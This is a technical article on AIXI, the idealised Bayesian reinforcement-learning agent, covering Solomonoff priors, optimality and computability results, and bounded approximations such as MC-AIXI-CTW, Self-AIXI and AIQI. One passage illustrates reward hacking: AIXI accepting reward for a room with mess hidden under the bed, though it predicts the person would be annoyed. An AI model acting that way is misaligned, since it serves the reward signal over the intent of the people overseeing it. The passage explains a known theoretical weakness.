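# AIXI and bounded Bayesian agents that learn both the world and a utility function

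## How AIXI learns about its world and chooses actions

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers prediction from data of unknown origin, with sequential decision theory, which covers choosing actions whose effects unfold over time. The agent initially assumes only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. It treats every such program as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more weight, drops those that contradict its experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted average over programs.

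No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the best understood upper bound on what a learning machine could do.

AIXI maximises reward, a number that arrives with each observation, and its designer fixes this goal in advance. A designer could instead write a utility function by hand, which is a rule that assigns a value to whole histories or to states of the world. Or the designer could build an agent that treats the right utility function as unknown and infers it from evidence while it learns how the world works. All of these agents must learn about the world and plan in it, and AIXI is the standard idealised account of both.

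### The loop of actions and percepts

Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At time step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_t$, here a number between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action, or assigns a probability to each action, given the history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the latest action.

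Hutter models the agent and its environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent's computation takes place outside the world it acts on. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, Aslanides (2016) calls this setup dualistic and points out that a real agent would be part of its environment.

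The framework otherwise assumes very little. Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, relies on the Markov property, which means that the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next. Many results also require ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI's environments need not have either property. The next percept may depend on anything that has happened since the start, so the whole history serves as the state, and no state ever occurs twice.

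The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of its rewards over time. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write it as

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return between 0 and 1. Hutter's original version has no discounting and adds up the rewards until a fixed last step $m$, the agent's lifetime. In both versions the agent has to look beyond the next reward. Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which the only reward comes at the end of a won game, where an agent that maximised just the next reward would play very badly.

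The value $V^\pi_\nu$ of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the policy's expected return there. If the designer knew the true environment $\mu$, they could in principle calculate the best policy. Because the designer does not know $\mu$, Hutter replaces it with a weighted average of all the candidate environments.

### Weighting programs by length

The weights come from Solomonoff's work of 1964. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, one that can run any program, and write each program $p$ as a string of $\ell(p)$ bits. Give the program the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so that every extra bit halves it. This is also the chance of producing that exact program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. The universal prior probability of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

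$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The star stands for any continuation. Hutter sees this formula as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. The shortest program for $x$ contributes one term to the sum above, so $\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(x)}$.

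That inequality leads to a strong guarantee about prediction. Let $x_{1:\infty}$ be an infinite sequence of bits that some program generates, such as the binary digits of π, and let $\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the predictor gives to the bit that actually comes next. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; -\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ln \xi(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;=\; -\tfrac12 \ln \xi(x_{1:\infty}) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln 2\cdot K(x_{1:\infty}).$$

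The first step holds because $(1-a)^2 \le -\tfrac12\ln a$ for any $a$ between 0 and 1. The equality holds because the probabilities of the successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence. The right-hand side is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If the shortest program for the sequence is 1,000 bits long, the squared errors add up to less than 347 over all time, so the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below one half at most 1,386 times. A similar bound holds when the data come from a computable probability distribution instead of a fixed sequence, and the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

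For an agent, the programs also have to respond to actions. Each one now takes the agent's actions as an input and outputs percepts. The weighted average of all the environments is the mixture environment:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}), \qquad w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ and $a_{1:t}$ are the percepts and actions of the first $t$ steps. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, since an environment assigns probabilities only to percepts. $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of environments considered, which for AIXI includes every computable one, and $w(\nu)$ is the starting weight of environment $\nu$. Summing $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over deterministic programs gives an equivalent mixture, as *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) notes, so AIXI can handle environments that involve chance.

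Some programs print percepts for a while and then compute forever without printing another, and no algorithm can identify all of them. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may therefore sum to less than one, which makes $\xi$ a semimeasure rather than a probability measure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss two interpretations of the missing probability. The first is that it is the agent's chance of dying. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while the other has a one-half chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. If successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the safe action has a value of 1 and always taking the dangerous one has a value of 2/3. The second interpretation is that the missing probability represents ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter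 know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of death.

### Updating the weights

As percepts arrive, AIXI revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu\mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}.$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the observed percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave them a lower one. If the environments are deterministic programs, every program that would not have output exactly these percepts drops to zero weight. The remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, so their ratios stay the same.

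A hypothesis with zero weight stays at zero, because Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them. Aslanides mentions that an agent that has ruled out the truth is informally said to be in "Bayes Hell". An agent avoids this if its prior gives the true process positive weight, a condition called a grain of truth. AIXI meets this condition whenever its environment is computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, regard this as a rather weak assumption because the class of hypotheses is so large.

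### Planning

With one step left to live, AIXI would compute the expected reward of each action under the current weights and take the best. With more steps left it works backwards from the end. Write $V(h)$ for the most reward that the agent can expect after history $h$, and set it to zero after the last step $m$. Then

$$V(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{e}\,\xi(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[r + V(hae)\bigr].$$

For each action the agent averages over the percepts that might follow, counting the immediate reward $r$ plus the best it could do from there, and then it takes the action with the highest average. Substituting the equation into itself until step $m$ gives the full AIXI rule:

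$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[\,r_t+\dots+r_m\,]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $p$ that outputs exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$ when the universal machine $U$ runs it on the actions $a_{1:m}$. The first $t-1$ of those actions and percepts are the agent's real past, so the sum excludes programs that contradict the past, which has the same effect as updating on it with Bayes' rule. The equation omits the denominator from Bayes' rule because it is the same for every action and cannot change which one is best. The bracket is the total reward from step $t$ to step $m$. Each $\sum_{e_k}$ averages over the possible percepts at step $k$, and each $\max_{a_k}$ picks the best action there. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action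 instead of its value.

Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose its next action. This makes information valuable. Suppose that a left button always gives a reward of 0.6 and that, according to two equally likely hypotheses, a right button either always gives 1 or always gives 0. With one step left, the agent should press left, since the right button's expected reward is only 0.5. With two steps left, it should press right. Half the time it will get 1 twice, and half the time it will get 0 and then switch to left for 0.6, so its expected total is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for pressing left twice.

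AIXI explores only for this reason. Genewein and colleagues explain that it has no bonus for novelty and stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

### An example with three hypotheses

In a small example of the whole procedure, the agent again has a left and a right button and considers three programs, of 3, 4 and 6 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64, which sum to 13/64. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the starting shares in the table.

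| Hypothesis | Rewards | Length | Share at the start | Share after left pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left always pays 1, right pays 0 | 3 bits | 8/13 | 8/9 |
| B | Right always pays 1, left pays 0 | 4 bits | 4/13 | 0 |
| C | Left pays 1 on the first step only, right pays 1 afterwards | 6 bits | 1/13 | 1/9 |

On the first step, left gives a reward of 1 if A or C is true, so its expected reward is 9/13. Right gives a reward of 1 only if B is true, so its expected reward is 4/13. AIXI also considers what it would learn, but this doesn't affect the choice here because it would find out whether B is true by pressing either button. Over two steps, the best plan that starts with left has a value of 21/13 and the best plan that starts with right has a value of 16/13, so AIXI presses left.

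Suppose that left pays 1. B predicted 0, so its weight falls to zero. A and C both predicted 1, so the observation doesn't change their relative weights. Dividing by their combined share of 9/13 turns A's 8/13 into 8/9 and C's 1/13 into 1/9. A is still eight times as likely as C, only because its program is three bits shorter.

For the second step, left has an expected reward of 8/9 and right has 1/9. Pressing either button would show whether A or C is true, so there is again nothing extra to learn from pressing right, and AIXI presses left again. If left gives a reward, only A remains. Otherwise, only C remains, and the agent presses right from then on, having lost a single reward.

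The real AIXI would never become quite so certain, because it also gives weight to programs in which left produces reward for exactly a thousand steps and then stops, and to endless other variations. Most of these are longer than A because they have to specify when the change comes, so they usually have little influence on what the agent does.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Hutter argued in 2007 that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The exact result behind this claim is narrower. The value of a policy in the mixture environment is the weighted average of its values in all the separate environments,

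$$V^\pi_\xi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu,$$

and AIXI is, by definition, a policy that makes this average as large as possible. In the usual term, it is Bayes-optimal for its prior. No other agent can expect more reward when the environment is drawn according to AIXI's own starting weights. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and they add that it does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment.

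No agent can act optimally in every environment. Hutter gives an example with two environments. In one, a first action of 0 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and a first action of 1 leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the effects are reversed. The agent must choose before it has seen anything, and either action leads to hell in one of the environments. AIXI picks the action that leads to heaven in the environment its prior makes more probable. If it is actually in the other environment, it stays in hell forever, even though it is Bayes-optimal.

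Researchers looked for guarantees that would not depend on the prior in this way. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) then showed that this does not distinguish AIXI from other policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival that does better in some environment, there is another computable environment that leads both to a point where they choose different actions, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's choice and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

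Researchers also hoped that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how this conjecture failed. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, but it may stop exploring too soon and never learn the value of actions it hasn't tried. Kim and Lee cite a general theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that, for any margin below 1/4, no deterministic policy is guaranteed to end up within that margin of the best achievable value in every environment. This value is the best the agent can still achieve from its current situation, so past mistakes, such as the one that leads to hell, do not fully explain the failure.

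This leaves Bayes-optimality, which is a real property but a relative one, since the prior depends on the choice of universal machine.

### Why AIXI cannot be computed

The agent cannot compute the sum over programs exactly. It would have to know which programs will ever print a matching string of percepts, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a running program will print anything more or run forever without further output. A computer can approximate the sum from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how far the approximation falls short. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that switching to another universal machine does not help, since none of the infinitely many Solomonoff priors is computable.

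In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI's actions, like its beliefs, are not computable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then there would also be a computable environment $\mu$ that runs this program to predict them. This environment gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent acts as predicted, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else.

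In $\mu$, AIXI follows its own policy and receives 0 at every step. As it learns to predict these results, the value it expects from continuing falls towards zero. But $\mu$ is also one of AIXI's hypotheses, with a starting weight $w_\mu$ above zero, and this weight never falls below $w_\mu$ because $\mu$ predicts every percept correctly. According to $\mu$, a single deviation would bring the maximum return, so AIXI must value deviating at $w_\mu$ or more. Eventually this exceeds the value of continuing, so a policy that maximises expected reward would deviate. This contradicts the assumption that AIXI never deviates, so the program cannot exist.

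A weaker standard is limit computability. A quantity meets it if some algorithm's successive guesses eventually settle on the right answer, even if no one can tell when they have settled. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter found that by default it is not. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and confirming a tie is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values. Another is that the original definition for an infinite lifetime counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, which makes values harder to compute. An agent is limit-computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and counts every reward it receives, whether or not the percepts later stop. Practical versions need much tighter limits on both the set of hypotheses and the depth of planning.

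### Learning how rewards arise and learning a goal

Hypotheses A, B and C in the example above are all about when rewards come, which AIXI doesn't know at first and has to learn. Genewein and colleagues describe the general case, in which the agent knows neither the dynamics of its world (how states follow from earlier states and actions) nor the function that assigns rewards. It has hypotheses about both and updates them together.

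AIXI does not learn its goal. In the AIXI rule, evidence affects only the sum over programs and never changes the bracket $[r_t+\dots+r_m]$. AIXI always maximises the total of the numbers that arrive as rewards, and it learns only how to get them.

Suppose a person rewards AIXI for tidying a room. Some of AIXI's programs will model that person in detail, including their wish for a tidy room and their habit of checking it with a quick glance. If one of these programs comes to hold nearly all the weight, AIXI will predict very accurately when the person gives a reward. But the person's wish affects AIXI's choices only through its effect on rewards. If the person rewards AIXI for a room with all the mess pushed under the bed, the reward counts in full. AIXI may well predict that the person would be annoyed to find the mess, but it has no way to treat the reward as a mistake.

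Wyeth and Hutter also note that AIXI covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal. They generalise AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with other utility functions. Someone still has to supply the function, however, and the agent does not revise it in response to percepts. To learn its goal, an agent would need hypotheses about what is valuable as well as about its environment, and a rule for which percepts count as evidence about value.

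## How finite computers approximate AIXI

At every step, AIXI averages the predictions of every program that fits its history and searches through every possible sequence of future actions and percepts. A real computer could not finish either task. Joel Veness and colleagues, who built the first practical agent from the theory, call the averaging "learning" and the search "planning" in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*.

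Updating beliefs and planning would both take a lot of computation even with a finite list of hypotheses. An agent that keeps a separate weight for each hypothesis has to update every weight after each percept. The computation needed for planning grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. With 2 actions and 4 possible percepts, each extra step multiplies the number of futures by 8, so looking 10 steps ahead means comparing more than a billion futures.

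### Limits on program length and running time

Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, AIXItl, runs every program shorter than $l$ bits for less than $t$ computation steps. Each program is a complete candidate agent rather than a hypothesis about the world. Each reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

A bad program could output a huge estimate, so AIXItl accepts an estimate only if there is a proof that it is not too high. Veness and colleagues describe this as maximising a provable lower bound on the true value. AIXItl does not specify how the candidate programs model the world or plan.

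AIXItl is computable, but each decision can take about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps because there are almost $2^l$ programs shorter than $l$ bits. With $l = 100$, that means running about $10^{30}$ programs. Veness and colleagues consider such algorithms impractical in general, although brute force works in tiny settings, such as repeated games where each player has two moves.

The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, changes only the learning half of AIXI. It penalises programs for running time as well as length, whereas the universal prior ignores running time. Roughly, a program that takes twice as long gets half the weight. Very slow programs then matter so little that a computer can ignore them and still approximate the predictions to any desired accuracy.

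*The New AI* describes AIS, a variant of AIXI that replaces AIXI's prior with the speed prior. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the speed prior dominates the true environment, meaning that the prior always gives the data at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the environment gives them. The speed prior may not dominate an environment that takes too long to compute. AIS is exactly Bayesian and still has to search every possible future.

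### Mixing context trees

Veness and colleagues' agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, reduces the computation by replacing the mixture of all programs with a much smaller one that a computer can calculate exactly, and the full search with random sampling. "CTW" stands for context tree weighting, an existing method for predicting strings of bits, and "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, a term for methods that rely on random samples.

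The agent writes its history as a string of bits. Each of its hypotheses is a prediction suffix tree, which predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. In one of the paper's examples, the tree checks the last bit. If that bit is 1, the tree uses a single probability regardless of the earlier bits. If it is 0, the tree also checks the bit before it. The string 1110 ends in 10, and for that ending the tree gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit will be 1.

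The trees learn these probabilities by counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a given context so far, the tree gives the next bit a probability of

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1. Three zeros and a single one would give the 0.3 in the example.

As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses start with more weight. A binary code describes the shape of each tree, and a tree with a code of $\Gamma$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$. If trees may look at up to three bits, the example tree has the code 10100, so its weight is 1/32.

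The number of trees grows extremely fast. There are 26 trees that look at no more than three bits and 458,330 that look at no more than five, and MC-AIXI-CTW uses contexts of 32 to 96 bits. Context tree weighting avoids handling the trees one by one. It stores a single large tree that contains all the smaller ones and calculates a probability $P_w$ at each branching point $n$:

$$P_w^n = \tfrac12 P_{\text{count}}^n + \tfrac12 P_w^{n0}P_w^{n1}.$$

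The first term is the probability of the data if older bits make no difference, so a single pair of counts is enough. The second is the probability of the data if the next older bit matters, so its values 0 and 1 need separate predictions. At the deepest level only the counts remain. The value at the root equals the weighted average over all the trees, and each new bit changes only the branching points along one path. The work per bit therefore grows in proportion to the depth, while the number of trees grows doubly exponentially.

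With a maximum depth of one, there are two trees, each with a starting weight of 1/2. One uses no context, and the other uses the last bit. For example, the string 010101 might follow a 1 that serves only as context. The tree without context counts three zeros and three ones, and it gives 010101 a probability of 5/1024. The other tree counts only zeros after a 1 and only ones after a 0. It gives 010101 a probability of 25/256, which is 20 times as high, so its weight rises to 20/21. For the next bit, it gives 0 a probability of 7/8, while the tree without context gives 1/2. The weighted average is 6/7.

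An agent's model also has to account for the agent's own actions. MC-AIXI-CTW adds the bits of each action to the context but never predicts them. It also uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, so that, for example, the statistics for an observation bit are not mixed with those for a reward bit.

This agent is approximately Bayesian because it does exact Bayesian updating, but only on a restricted set of hypotheses. If the next percept depends only on a limited stretch of recent history, and in the same way at all times, the agent's average squared prediction error after $n$ steps shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$. If the world cannot be predicted well from a limited number of recent bits, the agent will predict poorly however much data it gets.

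### Searching simulated futures

For planning, MC-AIXI-CTW uses its context trees as a simulator. It builds a search tree of possible futures, starting from its current history. In each simulation, it follows the search tree to a point it has not explored and adds that point to the tree. It then simulates random actions until it reaches the planning horizon, drawing each percept from the context trees. It adds up the rewards and updates the average at every point it passed through. When time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average.

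Within the search tree, the agent has to decide which actions deserve more simulations. After trying every action at least once, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward in simulations that took action $a$ after history $h$, and $T$ counts the visits to each point. The fraction scales this average to account for the $m$ steps left and for rewards that lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The square root is large for actions with few simulations, and the constant $C$ sets its weight. The search therefore simulates promising actions more often but never stops trying the others, and its estimates converge to those of the full search as the number of simulations grows.

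During a simulation, the context trees update on simulated percepts as if they were real, so the search can account for the value of the information an action provides. The agent reverses these updates after each simulation.

In practice, the agent planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for much of this information to become useful. Veness and colleagues therefore also made the agent take random actions, with a probability that declined over time.

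They tested it in 2010 on eight small problems and a version of the arcade game Pacman. In Tiger, one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. The agent receives a reward of -100 for opening the wrong door, 10 for finding the gold, and -1 for listening, which correctly indicates the tiger's location 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the reward for the gold is 30, and the agent starts in a chair. Listening is informative only while the agent is seated, but it has to stand up before it can open a door.

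The table gives the average reward per step over 5,000 steps without random actions. In the last column, a simpler planner replaces the search tree. It tries each possible first action followed by random ones.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Score | Score with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
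| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues describe these scores as optimal or nearly optimal. In Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent did at least as well as two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever a comparison was possible. The search tree made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to perform several steps in the right order. On most of the other problems, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning.

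The Pacman game had about $10^{60}$ possible states, and the agent could see only a small part of its surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because a context tree for such data would be very large and need too much experience.

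### Self-AIXI predicts its own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments but replaces the search for the best plan with learned predictions of its own behaviour. It uses these predictions to work out what would follow each possible next action.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, give the formulas. The agent has a second mixture, $\zeta$, made up of policies. After every action it gives more weight to the policies that predicted the action well:

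$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

Let $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ be the expected return in environment $\nu$ from taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Self-AIXI averages this over both mixtures and takes the action with the highest result:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^\pi_\nu(h,a).$$

This formula takes a maximum only at the present step, whereas AIXI's takes one at every future step. The agent improves on its predicted behaviour by one action, learns to predict the improved behaviour, and repeats the process. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may work similarly, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

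In its general form, Self-AIXI is no more computable than AIXI, because it still uses mixtures over infinitely many programs. It approximates the planning, but its beliefs about the world and itself are exactly Bayesian.

Improving one action at a time can leave the agent stuck. Suppose a button gives a reward of 0.1 per press, and a lever gives a reward of 1 per pull, but only from the second pull in a row. If the agent expects to go back to the button after one pull, it expects that pull to earn nothing and forgo the button's 0.1. It never pulls the lever, so it gets no evidence that it would pull it twice.

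Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's, and Hayashi and Takahashi rely on that result. Kim and Lee regard some of the assumptions behind it as unjustified, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves by counterexample that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. Looking a few steps further ahead does not solve the problem in general, because for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a choice of universal machine for which the agent never converges to the best long-run plan.

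To fix this, Kim and Lee make the agent take a random action with small probability $\tau$ at every step, so every finite sequence of actions remains possible, including two pulls of the lever. They prove that this version eventually comes within some margin of the best achievable value, provided its mixtures include the true environment and its own policy. The margin depends on $\tau$.

### AIQI predicts returns

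Kim and Lee also propose AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction, where Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action), an agent that has no model of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free in this way. The agent learns how much reward tends to follow an action without learning what else will happen. AIQI's hypotheses are return-predictors, rules that give a probability for each possible return after a given history and action.

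The full return includes rewards from the indefinite future, so AIQI predicts the return over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels:

$$z_t=\frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M}.$$

Here $R_{t,H}$ is the usual discounted return, except that it leaves out every reward after the first $H$.

To learn from its past, the agent needs a history of which returns followed which actions, but it does not yet know the most recent returns. If $H=3$ and the agent is about to act at step 10, the return from step 8 still depends on the reward at step 10, so the latest complete return is the one from step 7.

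Kim and Lee therefore include only every $N$th past return in the agent's history, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N=3$, the agent at step 10 uses the returns from steps 1, 4 and 7, and at step 11 it uses those from steps 2, 5 and 8. It keeps $N$ separate mixtures of return-predictors, one for each of these sequences, and updates each by Bayes' rule.

To choose an action, AIQI calculates the average predicted return

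$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_{z} z\,\psi(z\mid ha),$$

where $\psi$ is the mixture that applies at the current step. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$, and otherwise it picks an action at random. It does not simulate any futures.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can get within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value still achievable from its situation. With probability one, the shortfall eventually falls to $\varepsilon$ or less (in the limit) and stays there, in every environment of the class. The theorem requires

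$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\quad M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\quad \gamma^H\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\quad N\ge H+\log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5}.$$

For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent could take at most one random action in a thousand steps. It would need at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps and a period of 104.

The proof first shows that the predicted returns converge to the true ones. AIQI's usual action is then close to the best single action, assuming that the agent behaves as usual afterwards. Kim and Lee extend this result to long plans by applying it at each step of a hypothetical future. Random actions keep every such future possible, and the gap between $N$ and $H$ ensures that the predictions are good throughout. Discounting makes any loss beyond the end of that future small.

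The theorem's main condition is that each mixture must give positive weight to the true probabilities of returns under AIQI's own policy. This grain-of-truth condition covers the agent as well as the world, and the agent's policy depends on the mixtures themselves. The theorem does not limit how long the agent may take to reach the margin, and it does not count value that the agent lost earlier, for instance because a random action led it into a trap.

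AIQI also depends heavily on which policy produced its data. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, the environment runs in episodes of $H$ steps and gives a reward only at the end of each episode. The reward is 1 for choosing action 1 at every step, 0 for starting with action 1 and then deviating, and a small amount, say 0.2, for starting with any other action. Suppose that AIQI learns from the history of another policy, which starts with action 1 in some episodes but then completes the sequence only 10% of the time. Starting with action 1 gave an average reward of 0.1 in that history, so AIQI prefers the other actions. AIXI could instead use what it had learned about the environment to work out that choosing action 1 at every step gives the highest reward.

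In an appendix, Kim and Lee test a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with context trees. They compare it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, running each experiment eight times. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same amount of computing time on all three, mainly because it doesn't run the simulations that MC-AIXI-CTW uses to plan.

This shows that it is faster, but not that it eventually plays better. Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW 200 simulations per decision in the two games and only 40 in the grid, to keep the running time manageable, while Veness and colleagues had used 500 during training. Kim and Lee say that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation. They also set $N$ equal to $H$, although their theorem requires a longer period, so the experiments do not test the agent the theorem describes.

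### Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

A neural network can also learn to do the averaging. Suppose a computer repeatedly picks a random program, runs it and trains a network to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The network never sees the program, so the best it can do is average over all the programs that might have produced the output so far, weighted by how probable each one is. A network that minimizes the average log loss, $-\log \rho(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, where $\rho$ is the probability it gives to the next symbol, therefore makes the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture. After training, the network can adapt to each new sequence by reading it, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

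In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this with programs for a universal machine. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, keeping at most 256 symbols of output. They then trained several kinds of network, including Transformers, the type behind most large language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

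The clearest evidence comes from a simpler test, in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on data from randomly chosen suffix trees. Context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian predictions for this data, so they compared the networks against it. On sequences of 256 symbols, the same length as in training, the largest Transformers and LSTMs predicted about as well as the exact method. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better. The Transformers had learned to imitate Bayesian updating well only for sequences of a familiar length.

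The exact answer for data from the universal machine cannot be computed, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared their networks with a loose benchmark calculated from the programs behind the data. All the networks did better than this benchmark, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. Transformers trained on this data also became slightly more accurate on a separate set of tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in large language models may be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff's method, but say that they cannot guarantee that their own networks are universal.

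No real training run reaches the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study what happens when a predictor $\rho$ falls short by a small amount. Let $\eta$ be its extra log loss, in bits, compared with the exact mixture $\xi$, when the data come from $\xi$ itself. For an environment $\mu$ with a starting weight of $w_\mu$, they prove that the total expected squared error of $\rho$ is at most

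$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

Dividing by $w_\mu$ makes the bound much larger in rare environments. With $\eta=0.001$ and $w_\mu=2^{-30}$, the bound is about 1.2 million, compared with about 21 for the exact mixture. But the weighted average of the extra error over all environments is at most $\eta\ln2$, or about 0.0007.

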